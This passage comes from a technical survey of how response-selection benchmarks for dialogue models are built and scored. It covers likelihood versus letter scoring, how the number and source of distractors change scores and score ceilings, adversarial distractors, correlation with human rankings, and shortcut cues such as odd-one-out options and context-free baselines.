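Letters worked better for exam questions, some of which make no sense without the options, such as those that begin "Which of the following". Likelihood worked better when the options continued a text, as in one illustration that describes a man putting bread in a toaster and asks what he does moments later. Lee and colleagues suggest that continuing a text is close to what language models learn in training, which is to predict the next words. Adding up to ten solved examples to the prompt narrowed the differences but often didn't remove them.

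A reply is also a continuation, so likelihood might do better in response selection. PersonaMem, from Jiang and colleagues, offers a small test. It contains more than 180 chat histories in which 20 invented users talk to an assistant about food, travel, therapy and 12 other topics. Each history has 10, 20 or 60 sessions, and the longest run to about a million tokens. The users' preferences change over time. One user loves Italian food, then discovers a gluten allergy, and later mentions a trip to an Italian restaurant. The gold reply asks about the allergy and guesses that the restaurant had a gluten-free pizza.

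Three annotators checked 90 of the roughly 6,000 questions, and a majority judged the gold reply better than all the distractors in 90% of those checked. Their agreement on this was only moderate, so a perfect score would not mean much more than a score in the low nineties.

In the main test, 15 models saw the candidates in random order and briefly explained their choice. GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash tied for first at 52%, the average was 43%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last at 26%, about what guessing would give. The reasoning models o1 and o4-mini had no clear advantage, scoring 50% and 48%.

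The models did best when the reply had to recall why a user's preference had changed, averaging 72%. They averaged 43% when the reply had to reflect the user's latest preference and 36% when it had to apply a known preference to a new situation. They scored below chance when the user wanted a new idea. This suggests that the models could often find a fact in the history but had more trouble using it, though the candidate replies may also have been harder for some types of question than for others.

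Jiang and colleagues then scored three openly available models by length-averaged likelihood on the shortest histories. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model they tested both ways on these histories, got 46% by likelihood and 41% by letter. The direction fits the pattern for continuations, but the difference is five points and comes from one model. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also got 46% by likelihood, so scoring this way showed no benefit from its size.

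The likelihood test is still a form of selection, although the paper calls it the "generative" setting and describes it as more realistic because a chatbot talking to a user has no list of options. The testers supply four finished replies and calculate how probable each one is under the model. The model doesn't see the other candidates when it scores a reply, but it doesn't write anything either. It can rank the gold reply first and still be unlikely to write it.

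### When the wording changes

Likelihood scoring also depends on how the test's author phrased the options. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained matching models on English text and on a Spanish translation of it, so that both had access to the same knowledge. On school science questions in each model's own language, the smaller English model led its Spanish counterpart by 5.3 points under summed likelihood and 8.0 points under the per-token average. The gap was still 4.4 points after correcting for common answers. When the two models wrote their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

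The researchers also reworded the options. Replacing only the correct answer with its most probable paraphrase raised the smaller English model's accuracy by about 8 points, while doing the same to only the distractors lowered it by about 12. Choosing the most probable wording for one side was bound to help that side, so only the size of the change matters. To correct for this, they score up to six wordings of every option and keep each option's highest score, which reduced the gaps between the English and Spanish models to less than one point.

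The remedy is harder to apply to conversation, where a reply's wording matters as well as its meaning. "You may stay at my residence" makes Maya the same offer as "Come to mine", but it would be strange in a text from a friend.

Changing the question format also affects a model's answers. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 exam questions as multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. The model GLM4-9B got only 12% of the test items right in all four formats. Training it on all four raised this to 20%, while extra training on multiple choice alone mainly improved its multiple-choice score.

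## How do the wrong candidates change the result?

The wrong candidates can change a model's score as much as the scoring rule or the wording does. The tester decides how many to include, where to get them and whether anyone checks them, and each of these choices can raise or lower the same model's accuracy.

### The length of the list

Suppose a model gives the gold reply w times as much weight as each distractor, and chooses in proportion to the weights. A list of N candidates has N − 1 distractors, so

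accuracy = w / (w + N − 1)

If w is 1, the model has no preference and its accuracy is 1/N, the chance level. The table uses w = 9.

| Candidates | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 75% | 50% | 32% | 8% |
| Chance level | 50% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 1% |

The model prefers the gold reply equally strongly in every column. A score of 90% on pairs can therefore reflect the same ability as 50% on lists of ten, so scores from lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

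The formula can't reliably convert one score into the other either, because it assumes that every item is equally hard. A second model might always pick the gold reply on 80% of items and guess on the rest. It would also score 90% on pairs, but it would score 82% on lists of ten and 80% on lists of 100, which is 72 points more than the first model scores on lists of 100.

Real models fall somewhere between the two. *Sequential Matching Network* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2016) lists results on the Ubuntu corpus for both pairs and lists of ten. An LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, scored 90.1% on pairs. That corresponds to a w of about 9 and a predicted 50% on lists of ten, but the LSTM scored 63.8%. The prediction is much further off for a system from the seventh Dialog System Technology Challenge, described in *Sequential Attention-based Network for Noetic End-to-End Response Selection*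 (2019). The system scored 64.5% with 100 candidates and 6.7% with 120,000, while the formula would give it 0.15% on the longer list.

A longer list can reverse the order of two models. Wu and colleagues' table shows a simple neural network well ahead of word comparison on pairs (76.8% to 65.9%), but word comparison slightly beat the network on the Ubuntu lists of ten (41.0% to 40.3%). Word comparison probably behaves like the second imaginary model. It will find the gold reply among almost any distractors if the reply repeats a rare word from the context, but it can only pick at random if the two share no words. A method that found the gold reply on 32% of items and picked at random on the rest would score 66% on pairs and 39% on lists of ten, close to word comparison's actual scores.

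### What a short random list leaves out

Researchers who test recommender systems face the same problem. They may rank the item a user actually chose against the whole catalogue, or save time by ranking it against a small random sample. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) works out how often an item with a given place in the full ranking would reach the top of a sampled one. To come first, it has to avoid every item that the model ranks above it. If it stands in place R among M items, and the tester draws S others at random, the chance of this is roughly

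(1 − (R − 1)/(M − 1))^S

A chatbot might rank the gold reply 1,001st among its 120,000 stored replies, and so never send it. In a test with 99 random distractors, that reply would still come first 44% of the time, and with nine distractors, 93% of the time.

This can mislead a tester choosing between two chatbots. Suppose that, when searching the full store, one ranks the gold reply first in 10% of conversations and at random in the rest, while the other always ranks it 100th. In use, the first chatbot would send the gold reply 10% of the time and the second would never send it. On a test with 99 random distractors, the first scores about 11% and the second 92%.

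Averaging over many samples wouldn't fix this. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, start from Rendle and Krichene's argument that sampled scores are inconsistent with full rankings even in expectation. It is less clear how often the order changes in practice. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (2021) reviews one comparison on film ratings in which two models kept their order whatever the sample size, and others in which the order changed with the sampling.

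The problem is most serious for retrieval chatbots, which search a large store of replies in actual use. A generative model doesn't search a list of replies, but a test with a short random list still won't separate a good model from a mediocre one if both can easily rule out every distractor.

*Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* notes that stronger samples, made up of items that a model would rank highly, bring the result closer to that of the full ranking. In dialogue, a tester could replace messages about soaking beans with replies that mention flights and hotels. But the replies a good model ranks highly are also the most likely to be good replies.

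### A ceiling on the score

Acceptable distractors limit how well even a perfect judge can do. Suppose each distractor is acceptable with probability a, independently of the others. The judge recognises every acceptable reply but can't tell which one the person sent, so it picks among them at random.

With a = 5% and a single distractor, the gold reply is the only acceptable one on 95% of items. On the other 5% the judge has to toss a coin, which gives an expected score of 97.5%. For a list of N candidates, averaging over every possible number of acceptable distractors gives

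expected accuracy = (1 − (1 − a)^N) / (N × a)

Suppose each wrong candidate has a 5% chance of also being a good reply. A judge who recognised every good reply, but had to guess among them, would score 93% with four candidates, 80% with ten and 64% with twenty. A model that scored 64% on a list of twenty might therefore already recognise good replies as well as that judge.

Some evidence supports the 5% figure. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, took random replies from a collection of everyday conversations and asked people to check 500 of them against the contexts they were supposed not to fit. The checkers confirmed that 95% were irrelevant. With a sample of 500, the true share of acceptable replies could be from about 3% to 7%, which puts the ceiling for ten candidates between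 88% and 74%. The researchers had avoided short replies that might suit any context. A tester who didn't would probably get more acceptable distractors, such as the "Oh no, that's awful" on Maya's list.

The share of distractors that are acceptable also depends on the subject. *MuTual* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites a score of 85.8% on Ubuntu lists of ten for a system based on BERT, Google's 2018 language model. By the formula, a perfect judge could score that high only if no more than about 3.5% of the distractors were acceptable. That is plausible for technical chat, since advice about a sound card rarely answers a question about disk partitions.

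A judge can also score higher than the formula predicts if the gold reply tends to be better than the acceptable distractors. Most people would choose the sofa offer for Maya over "Oh no, that's awful", though both are normal replies. The formula counts them as equally good, so it is more of a warning than a strict limit.

### Letting people label the candidates

A tester can avoid penalising good replies by asking people to label every candidate. Wu and colleagues did this for the Douban Conversation Corpus, a set of Chinese conversations from a social networking site. To imitate a working retrieval chatbot, they built a query for each of 1,000 conversations from its last turn and five keywords from the earlier turns. They then searched 15 million post-and-reply pairs from the microblogging service Weibo. The search returned ten candidates per conversation, and three people judged whether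 each was a natural reply to the whole context, with the majority deciding the label.

They accepted an average of 1.18 candidates out of ten, or about 12%, more than double the share that Sai and colleagues found among random replies. Whether a reply is acceptable is partly a matter of opinion, and they agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

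Only 667 of the conversations had an acceptable candidate, and the researchers dropped the other third because every model would have failed on them. The scores therefore apply only to conversations for which the search found an acceptable reply, but a chatbot would have to answer the rest too.

When a list can have several correct replies, accuracy needs a new definition. Precision at 1 counts an item as correct if the top-ranked candidate is any of the acceptable ones. Wu and colleagues also report a version of Recall@1 that divides by the number of acceptable candidates, so the score on an item with three of them can be at most 0.33. Their best model by precision scored 39.7% on that measure but 23.3% on their Recall@1. A reader who compared the second figure with an ordinary Recall@1 would badly underrate the model.

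Precision on Douban was also far below the scores on Ubuntu, where the same model picked the gold reply from ten candidates 72.6% of the time. Word comparison fell from 41.0% on Ubuntu to 18.0% on Douban, about what random choice would give there, since the remaining conversations have about 1.8 acceptable candidates each. The retrieved candidates probably account for much of the drop, because a keyword search returns replies that share words with the conversation whether or not they answer it. But the language and topics were also different, and the models had trained on random distractors.

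The seventh Dialog System Technology Challenge allowed several correct replies in another way. Yoshino and colleagues describe a variant, for conversations between students and academic advisers, in which each list of 100 candidates held one to five correct replies, all paraphrases of one another. On the part of the data used for the ranking, the Recall@1 of the system in *Sequential Attention-based Network for Noetic End-to-End Response Selection* rose from 21.4% with one correct reply to 29.0% with up to five, partly because extra correct replies raise the chance of a lucky guess.

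Candidates written by chatbots are acceptable even more often than retrieved ones. Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue*, collected conversations between real users and a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa. For each user turn, several programs proposed a reply, some by filling in templates and others with a language model. Annotators accepted a reply if it was relevant and didn't contradict what the chatbot had said. They accepted 19% of the replies in the training data and 32% in the test data.

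The next table applies the formula to these shares to show the ceiling that would result if a tester added one gold reply and counted all the other candidates as wrong without checking them.

| Source of the distractors | Acceptable | 4 candidates | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random everyday replies, short ones avoided (Sai and colleagues) | 5% | 93% | 80% | 64% |
| Retrieved by keyword (Wu and colleagues) | 12% | 83% | 60% | 38% |
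| Written by a chatbot's components (Hedayatnia and colleagues, test data) | 32% | 61% | 31% | 16% |

Different people judged each set, following different instructions, so the shares are only roughly comparable. The direction of the difference makes sense, though, because a program designed to write good replies will sometimes produce one. A tester who uses its replies as distractors therefore needs someone to remove the good ones.

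### Making the distractors harder

A tester can also pay people to write difficult distractors instead of searching for them. Sai and colleagues did this for DailyDialog++, an extension of the DailyDialog conversations. Annotators picked words from the context, or closely related words, and used them in a reply that didn't fit. In one conversation, someone calls push-ups "a piece of cake", and a distractor asks whether the other person would like to eat a piece of cake before the gym. Two more annotators checked each reply and rewrote or removed any that were borderline. The dataset has five such distractors and five good replies for each of 11,429 contexts.

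The researchers then tested models that judge one reply at a time as good or bad, so guessing scores 50%. All the models in the table had trained with random distractors.

| Model | Good replies against random ones | Good replies against written distractors |
|---|---|---|
| DEB | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| RUBER-Large | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| RUBER | 78.2% | 65.0% |
| BERT+DNN | 74.7% | 60.1% |
| BERT regressor | 73.4% | 67.6% |

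DEB is Sai and colleagues' own model, a version of BERT trained on 727 million Reddit exchanges. It leads by six points with random distractors (first column), but comes third when the wrong replies share words with the conversation (second column). The BERT regressor rises from last to second. A developer who tested only with random distractors would have picked DEB. Most of the errors came from accepting bad replies rather than rejecting good ones.

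MuTual, from Cui and colleagues, is a selection test with written distractors. Its 8,860 items are based on English listening exams for students in China, in which a student hears a conversation and answers a question with three options. Annotators cut off each conversation after the clue to the answer appeared. They turned the right option into the correct reply and the two wrong ones into distractors, then wrote a third distractor themselves.

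In one item, a restaurant customer tells a member of staff that everything was perfect. The gold reply thanks her for the compliment. One distractor apologises that she didn't have a good time, another says goodbye to a brother, and the last tells "honey" to hurry or they will be late for dinner. Each distractor would make sense in some conversation, but not in this one. The annotators copied phrases from the context into the distractors, so word overlap with the context hardly helps to identify the gold reply. In the distractors, 10.6% of the words also appear in the context, compared with 10.0% in the gold replies.

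| Recall@1 | Ubuntu, 10 candidates | MuTual, 4 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 10% | 25% |
| Word comparison | 41.0% | 27.9% |
| LSTM | 63.8% | 26.0% |
| Sequential Matching Network | 72.6% | 29.9% |
| BERT | 85.8% | 64.8% |

Every model does worse on MuTual than on the Ubuntu corpus, although MuTual's candidate lists are less than half as long. For the two networks in the middle of the table, some of the drop may come from a lack of training data, since MuTual has about 7,000 training items and the Ubuntu corpus has a million pairs. Word comparison needs very little training, so its drop to near chance is better evidence that MuTual's wrong candidates are harder.

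RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, scored 71.3%, the highest of the models Cui and colleagues tested. It put the gold reply in its top two 89.2% of the time, so it could usually rule out two distractors but not always the third. Three language researchers scored 93.8%, which suggests that few items are ambiguous. The models all date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores don't show how hard MuTual is for current ones.

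A second version, MuTual-plus, replaces one candidate in each item with a safe reply such as "Could you repeat that?" If the safe reply replaces the gold reply, it is the correct answer, because no other candidate fits. If it replaces a distractor, the gold reply is still the best. RoBERTa's score fell to 62.6% on this version, and to 55.8% if it had never seen safe replies in training. People still scored 93.0%, so they can tell when the safe reply is the best option.

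Changing a single distractor can also lower accuracy on a longer list. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, took lists of ten responses from Persona-Chat and replaced one of the nine random distractors with a line already said in the conversation. Accuracy fell from 91.4% to 82.0% for a BERT model trained on random distractors. These figures come from the column labelled mean reciprocal rank. That label and the Recall@1 label were presumably swapped, because the Recall@1 column has the higher numbers and Recall@1 can never exceed mean reciprocal rank.

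### Distractors in training

Most of these models were trained to choose between gold replies and random ones. A model can do well at this by checking whether a reply is on topic, so this training does little to teach it anything else. Gupta and colleagues examined chatbot output and found other kinds of mistake that such a model tends to miss. A reply may get the time wrong, contradict an earlier turn or come from the wrong speaker. In one of their examples, an interviewer asks what starting salary the candidate would expect, and the reply offers extra pay for overtime.

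They built two programs to produce distractors with such mistakes. The first, called mask-and-fill, blanks out parts of a suitable reply and has a language model fill the gaps using an unrelated conversation as context. "I enjoyed a lot at the hotels" can become "I enjoyed a lot at the marriage". The program can't reuse the original words and is much less likely to choose closely related ones, which helps prevent it from producing another good reply by accident. The second program takes keywords from the real conversation and writes a new reply around them, again using an unrelated conversation as context.

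The researchers then trained a ranking model on each kind of distractor and tested it on DailyDialog++ with six candidates, where guessing scores 17%.

| Distractors in training | Recall@1 with random distractors | Recall@1 with written distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.9% | 68.4% |
| Mask-and-fill | 82.1% | 75.8% |
| Keywords and related words | 82.8% | 78.8% |
| Written by people | 83.1% | 84.7% |

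Adding harder distractors to the random ones in training lowered the model's score by two or three points on the random test and raised it by 7 to 16 points on the human-written test. Training on human-written distractors gave the best results on that test, as expected when the same annotators produce the training and test examples.

High scores on hard distractors written by annotators are difficult to interpret, because the model may have learned what makes a reply fit or only how these annotators write bad ones. Sai and colleagues found evidence for both. When they trained RUBER-Large only on written distractors, its accuracy on them rose from 68.9% to 90.5%, but its accuracy with random distractors fell from 82.4% to 64.0%. A model that had learned what makes a reply fit should also have done well with random distractors. DEB lost only two points in the same experiment, and training on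 both kinds brought it to 88.7% with random distractors and 92.7% with written ones.

Adding the written distractors from just 100 contexts to DEB's training data raised its accuracy in spotting such distractors from 45.6% to 70.9%.

Hedayatnia and colleagues' experiment is closer to actual use. In their test, a model chooses among replies that a chatbot's own components proposed, and people labeled which replies were acceptable. They varied only the training data.

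| Training data for the same BERT model | Recall@1 |
|---|---|
| One good reply, random distractors from other conversations | 48.8% |
| One good reply, random distractors, half from the same conversation | 50.6% |
| One good reply, mask-and-fill distractors | 53.2% |
| One good reply, retrieved distractors similar to it | 53.3% |
| One good reply, chatbot replies that people had rejected | 62.8% |
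| All good replies, chatbot replies that people had rejected | 65.9% |

About a third of the test candidates are acceptable, so choosing at random would score around 32% or somewhat more. Against that baseline, training on random distractors taught the model little about choosing between plausible replies. In one conversation, a user says they like rock and their favourite band is the Arctic Monkeys. The model trained on random distractors chose a reply that ends by asking who their favourite artist is. The model trained on the human labels chose one that asks for their favourite rock song.

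According to the paper's abstract, the human-checked distractors gave a gain of 13 points over edited ones. That figure compares the last row of the table with the mask-and-fill row, but the last row also used more good replies in training. With one good reply in each case, the gain is just under 10 points. Some of this gain probably comes from familiarity, because the same programs wrote the rejected replies in training and the candidates in the test.

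BERT-FP scores highly on the Ubuntu corpus, where it must find the real message among random ones, but that skill didn't carry over to choosing among a chatbot's own proposals. On this task it scored only 48.6% after training on Ubuntu data, and 65.7% after training on the labelled replies.

Adding more automatic distractors improved scores up to a point, then lowered them. Hedayatnia and colleagues suggest that the extra distractors included acceptable replies, which trained the model to reject good answers.

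### Do better distractors make a better test?

A harder test isn't necessarily more useful. If the aim is to find the chatbot that writes the best replies, the distractors should make the ranking of chatbots by accuracy agree with a ranking by people. Sato and colleagues tested for this agreement with distractors they chose to be related to the gold reply but unacceptable.

They took the first four turns of DailyDialog conversations and treated the fourth as the gold reply. For each gold reply, they searched a large collection of film subtitles for ten lines with similar content words. They searched by the gold reply, rather than by the context as Wu and colleagues had done, so that the distractors would be close to the right answer and easy to compare with it.

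Five crowdworkers then rated how well each line worked as a reply, from 1 to 5, or gave it 0 if it was ungrammatical. The researchers removed a line if at least three workers gave it 3 or more, since it might be acceptable, or if at least three gave it 0. They dropped the whole question if at least three gave the gold reply 3 or less. When a question had six or more usable distractors left, they made a second question from the same context, using one of the removed acceptable lines as its gold reply.

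This left 1,019 questions with three distractors each. In one question, a tourist asks a passer-by to take a photo and points out the button to press. The gold reply is "Do I have to focus it?", and the distractors are "Could he not focus on that?", "But I do have ninja focus." and "Do not lose your focus!" The workers often disagreed about the exact rating (kappa 0.22) but agreed much more on whether a line was acceptable (kappa 0.63).

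Selecting the distractors made the test harder, as intended. Word comparison scored 67.1% with random distractors and 46.1% with selected ones. The lower score is well above the 25% expected by chance, so shared words still helped somewhat.

To compare the test with human opinion, Sato and colleagues trained ten generative models on film subtitles. Each model wrote replies to 56 of the contexts, and five people rated every reply. The average ratings gave a human ranking of the models. The researchers then ranked the models by their accuracy on all 1,019 questions under likelihood scoring, and repeated this with 100 different sets of random distractors.

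The same team reported a similar experiment with 20 models in a Japanese-language paper, *対話応答選択による対話応答生成モデルの評価* (佐藤, 赤間 and colleagues, 2020). The table gives the Spearman correlation between each ranking and the human ranking.

| Basis of the ranking | 10 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | −0.36 | −0.45 |
| BLEU-1 without the penalty for short replies | not reported | 0.68 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.35 | 0.50 |
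| Selection with random distractors | 0.43 (average) | 0.68 |
| Selection with chosen distractors | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Half of the human raters against the other half | 0.87 | 0.94 |

With ten models, the correlation of 0.48 had a p-value of 0.19. If selection accuracy were unrelated to human ratings, a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up about one time in five. It would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant by the usual standard with so few models. The chosen distractors' lead of 0.05 over random ones is tiny compared with this uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't establish that they are better.

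The larger experiment supports selection in general more firmly, since both correlations are significant (p < 0.001). Its models were also more varied, including DialoGPT, which had already been trained on Reddit conversations. Models that differ more in quality are easier to rank. But chosen distractors outperformed random ones by only 0.08, and twenty models are probably too few to confirm that difference. BLEU-1 without its length penalty did as well as selection with random distractors, so the penalty explains part of BLEU's poor result.

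The researchers' main conclusion is that their test agrees with people's judgments better than common measures such as BLEU do. *Evaluating Dialogue Response Generation Systems via Response Selection with Well-chosen False Candidates* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2022), a journal version, repeats this conclusion. At least for BLEU in its usual form, it has better support than the separate claim that the test beats one with random distractors.

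The ten-model experiment shows more clearly that results vary widely with the choice of random distractors. Across the 100 random sets, the correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.06 to 0.67, although the contexts, gold replies, models and human ratings stayed the same. Depending on the set used, a tester would have concluded that selection accuracy is almost unrelated to the quality of a model's writing or that the two are fairly closely related.

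Some of the ten models differed only in their settings, so their accuracies may have been close enough for new distractors to reorder them. Sato and colleagues used only one set of chosen distractors, so it isn't known whether a second set would have given a similar result.

A tester who uses random distractors can easily draw several sets and report how much the models' ranking changes between them. Publishing one fixed set lets everyone use the same test, but if that set happens to produce a bad ranking, everyone will get it.

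## Can a model choose correctly without following the conversation?

A model can pick the gold reply without relying much on the conversation. It may favour a candidate that repeats words from the last message. If three candidates offer Maya a hotel and one offers a sofa, it may choose the sofa because it is different. If a person wrote the gold reply and a program wrote the distractors, the model may tell them apart by style. Researchers call such cues shortcuts or artifacts, and several have built tests to measure how much models depend on them.

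### Repeating the conversation

The organisers of ConvAI2 ran two such tests on the leading entries that could rank candidates. In one, they added the partner's last message to the list of candidate replies. People rarely repeat what someone has just said to them, so a model that followed the conversation should have lost almost nothing. Most of the scores fell. Dinan and colleagues took this as a sign that the models probably relied too much on shared words. They also noted that the right rule is hard to learn, because a good reply usually shares some words with the last message but shouldn't copy it. Hugging Face's entry, which picked the gold reply from 80.7% of the ordinary 20-reply lists, held up best but still lost some accuracy.

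The other test changed the character descriptions. A person told to play someone with four children will probably mention four children, so a model can pick the reply that shares words with the description. The organisers paid people to rewrite the descriptions using few or none of the original words. For example, "I just got my nails done" became "I love to pamper myself on a regular basis". Hugging Face still came first, with a team called Little Baby close behind. The organisers' own retrieval model, which had scored 55.2% with the original descriptions, did much worse. Some of that drop may be because the rewriting lost information, since a person who loves being pampered may never have had their nails done.

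Whang, Lee and colleagues (2020) ran a harsher version of the repetition test on the Ubuntu corpus in *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?*. They replaced one of the nine random distractors with a random message from the same conversation and changed nothing else. They tested BERT and ELECTRA, a similar language model trained to spot words swapped in by another model.

| Recall@1, 10 candidates | Ordinary lists | With one line from the conversation |
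|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.0% | 19.9% |
| BERT with extra training on Ubuntu text | 86.2% | 20.3% |
| ELECTRA | 82.6% | 30.4% |
| ELECTRA with extra training on Ubuntu text | 86.1% | 32.9% |
| Average of the four | 84.2% | 25.9% |

With a single new distractor in the list, the models scored 58 points lower on average. Their mean reciprocal rank on the altered lists was 0.60, which is only possible if the gold reply came second on at least 70% of the items they got wrong. So the models could still tell the gold reply from the random messages, but presumably ranked the repeated line above both.

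This makes sense because training on random distractors mostly teaches a model to check whether a reply is on topic, and a line from the conversation passes that check. Extra training on Ubuntu text raised BERT's ordinary score by four points but its score on the altered lists by less than half a point. Whang and colleagues also found that scores on the altered lists tended to fall as ordinary training continued.

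The models then learned three more tasks alongside response selection: putting a missing message back in its place, finding a message from another conversation, and finding the message in a shuffled conversation that originally came just before the last one. With this training, the average score on the altered lists rose to 37.7%. The best model reached 43.7%, still half its ordinary score of 87.5%.

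A high score on the altered lists still wouldn't prove that a model follows the conversation, because a program could recover most of the lost points simply by deleting every candidate identical to an earlier message. The size of the drop also varies between datasets and models. When Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham made a similar change to lists from Persona-Chat, their BERT model lost only nine points.

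### Answering with the conversation hidden

A tester can find another kind of shortcut by hiding the context. The score a model gets when given only the question or the candidates is its *context-free baseline*. If this score is well above chance, something in the wording of the candidates reveals the answer.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) measured this on three of the general benchmarks from earlier sections, none of which tests dialogue: the harder school science questions of ARC, the exam questions of MMLU, and HellaSwag, in which the options continue a description. Four language models received the four options without the question or description, after 5 to 25 solved examples in the same form. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, they clearly beat the score they would have got by always choosing the most common correct letter. Llama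 2, with 70 billion parameters, scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline. Larger models tended to do better, so even if one generation of models does poorly on a benchmark without the questions, the next may do better.

One possible reason was that the models had memorised the test. To check, the researchers showed them the question with the correct answer printed in all four places, with four blank options, or with no options. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well on these prompts. The models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin.

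Another possibility is that some options sound right or wrong on their own. To check, Balepur and colleagues had the models label one option at a time as true or false. They converted the labels into a four-option score by assuming that the model would guess among the options it had labeled true. If it had labeled the correct answer and one other option true, it got half a point. On ARC and MMLU, the models did better when they saw all four options together, which suggests that they compared the options. Results on HellaSwag were mixed. Llama 2 gained more from seeing the other options than from seeing the question, while two other models did better with one option at a time.

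A model may also infer the question from the options. When Balepur and colleagues asked models to guess the missing question and then answer it, the models scored about as well on ARC and MMLU as they had from the options alone. The researchers read 50 of Llama 2's correct answers on ARC. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the guessed question, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. The researchers therefore warn against dismissing every correct answer given without the question as a trick, although guessing the question explains only part of the models' success. In dialogue, if four candidates all mention restaurants and wheat, a model might similarly guess that the user has an allergy without reading the conversation.

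When models were not shown the question, they scored highest on HellaSwag, the only one of the three benchmarks in which people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the models picked up on the difference in style. Dialogue tests can have the same problem. In at least half of the questions that Sato and colleagues built, the correct reply came from DailyDialog and the wrong ones came from film subtitles, so a model could raise its score by telling the two collections apart.

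Random distractors largely prevent a model from choosing the correct reply without seeing the context. In the Ubuntu corpus, the gold reply and the distractors are all messages from the same chat rooms, so any model should score close to chance when the context is hidden. Purpose-written distractors are harder to reject by topic, but their style may distinguish them from the gold reply.

### The odd one out

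Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, looked for shortcuts in conversations between users and assistants. Their benchmark, RealPref, has 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. A model reads a user's past conversations and then gets a request, such as where to stay in Japan. The same request comes in three forms:

- **Open-ended:** the model writes its own answer. Claude Sonnet 4 grades it from 1 to 5 on whether it shows awareness of the preference, whether it follows it, and how useful it is.
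- **Four-option:** the model picks from four sensible answers, of which one fits the preference best.
- **True-or-false:** the model sees the request with one of those four answers and decides whether it would suit the user. Each request has one version with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, so guessing scores 50%.

To compare the three forms, the researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 3.3, about 37,000 tokens of history each. The users never stated their preferences outright. For example, one user was willing to try the gym in an early conversation and later described how much fun they had dancing in a flash mob.

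On the four-option questions, the models generally scored far above the 25% chance level, with little difference between them. Their true-or-false scores were usually lower and closer to chance, although the answers came from the same lists. In repeated runs on 30% of the benchmark, however, GPT-5 mini got 81.5% of the true-or-false questions right and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 67.9%.

The open-ended answers separated the models most clearly. In an earlier version of the paper, with five models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did much better than the other three on all three ratings. Guo and colleagues suggest that a list of options helps a model search the history, because it can look for each one there. A model that writes its own answer has to identify the preference without that help.

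They also suspect that models exploit the list by choosing the option that differs from the rest. In one example, a user finds gym routines boring and prefers spontaneous activities. Asked for ways to stay active, the model can choose between community dance events, group classes at a gym, a structured home programme and a weightlifting schedule. The other three are routines, so the dance events stand out even to someone who knows nothing about the user.

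According to the paper, this is unavoidable when the preference is a dislike, since all three wrong options have to contain the thing the user dislikes. But the cue also appears in the paper's other printed example, where the user prefers traditional inns and the options are one traditional inn and three modern hotels. A tester could weaken the cue by making a wrong option stand out in some other way, for instance by making it the only cheap one.

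To test the idea, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answer both kinds of closed question without the conversation history, which they call a blind test. They also ran an easy test, in which they gave the model only the conversations that revealed the preference.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Four-option | True-or-false |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 25% | 50% |
| No history (blind test) | 56.3% | 54.6% |
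| Relevant conversations only (easy test) | 96–97% | 95–97% |

The two blind scores are similar, but their chance levels differ. If the model had identified some of the answers and guessed the rest, it would have needed to identify 42% of the four-option answers but only 9% of the true-or-false ones. A tester who compared a four-option score of 56% with the 25% expected from guessing would conclude that the model had retained a good deal of information about its users, even though it could have got that score without reading anything about them.

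The blind test covers only one model, and its result has another possible explanation besides choosing the odd one out. A list only requires the model to find the best option, while a true-or-false question also requires it to decide whether an option is good enough. Suppose a model rates dance events slightly above gym classes but would recommend both to anyone. It would choose correctly from the list but answer "true" to both true-or-false versions, scoring 50%. The one-at-a-time scores from Balepur and colleagues have the same weakness. Counting how often the model answers "true" would help distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, the four-option score is too high for a model that has been given no information about the user.

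Models score high on RealPref's four-option questions but lower on PersonaMem-v2, another personalisation test, where Jiang and colleagues found that leading models scored only 37% to 48%. GPT-5-Chat did about equally well on PersonaMem-v2 with four options (45.6%) and in open-ended answers (46.2%).

### A cue that misleads

Cues can also lower a score. Some questions in the first PersonaMem call for something new, such as a restaurant the user hasn't ordered from before. The 15 models that Jiang and colleagues tested averaged 18% on these questions, and 12 of them scored below the 25% chance level. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 6%. Only GPT-4.5 (27%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (28%) scored above chance. On the longest histories, the four models that could process them averaged 13%.

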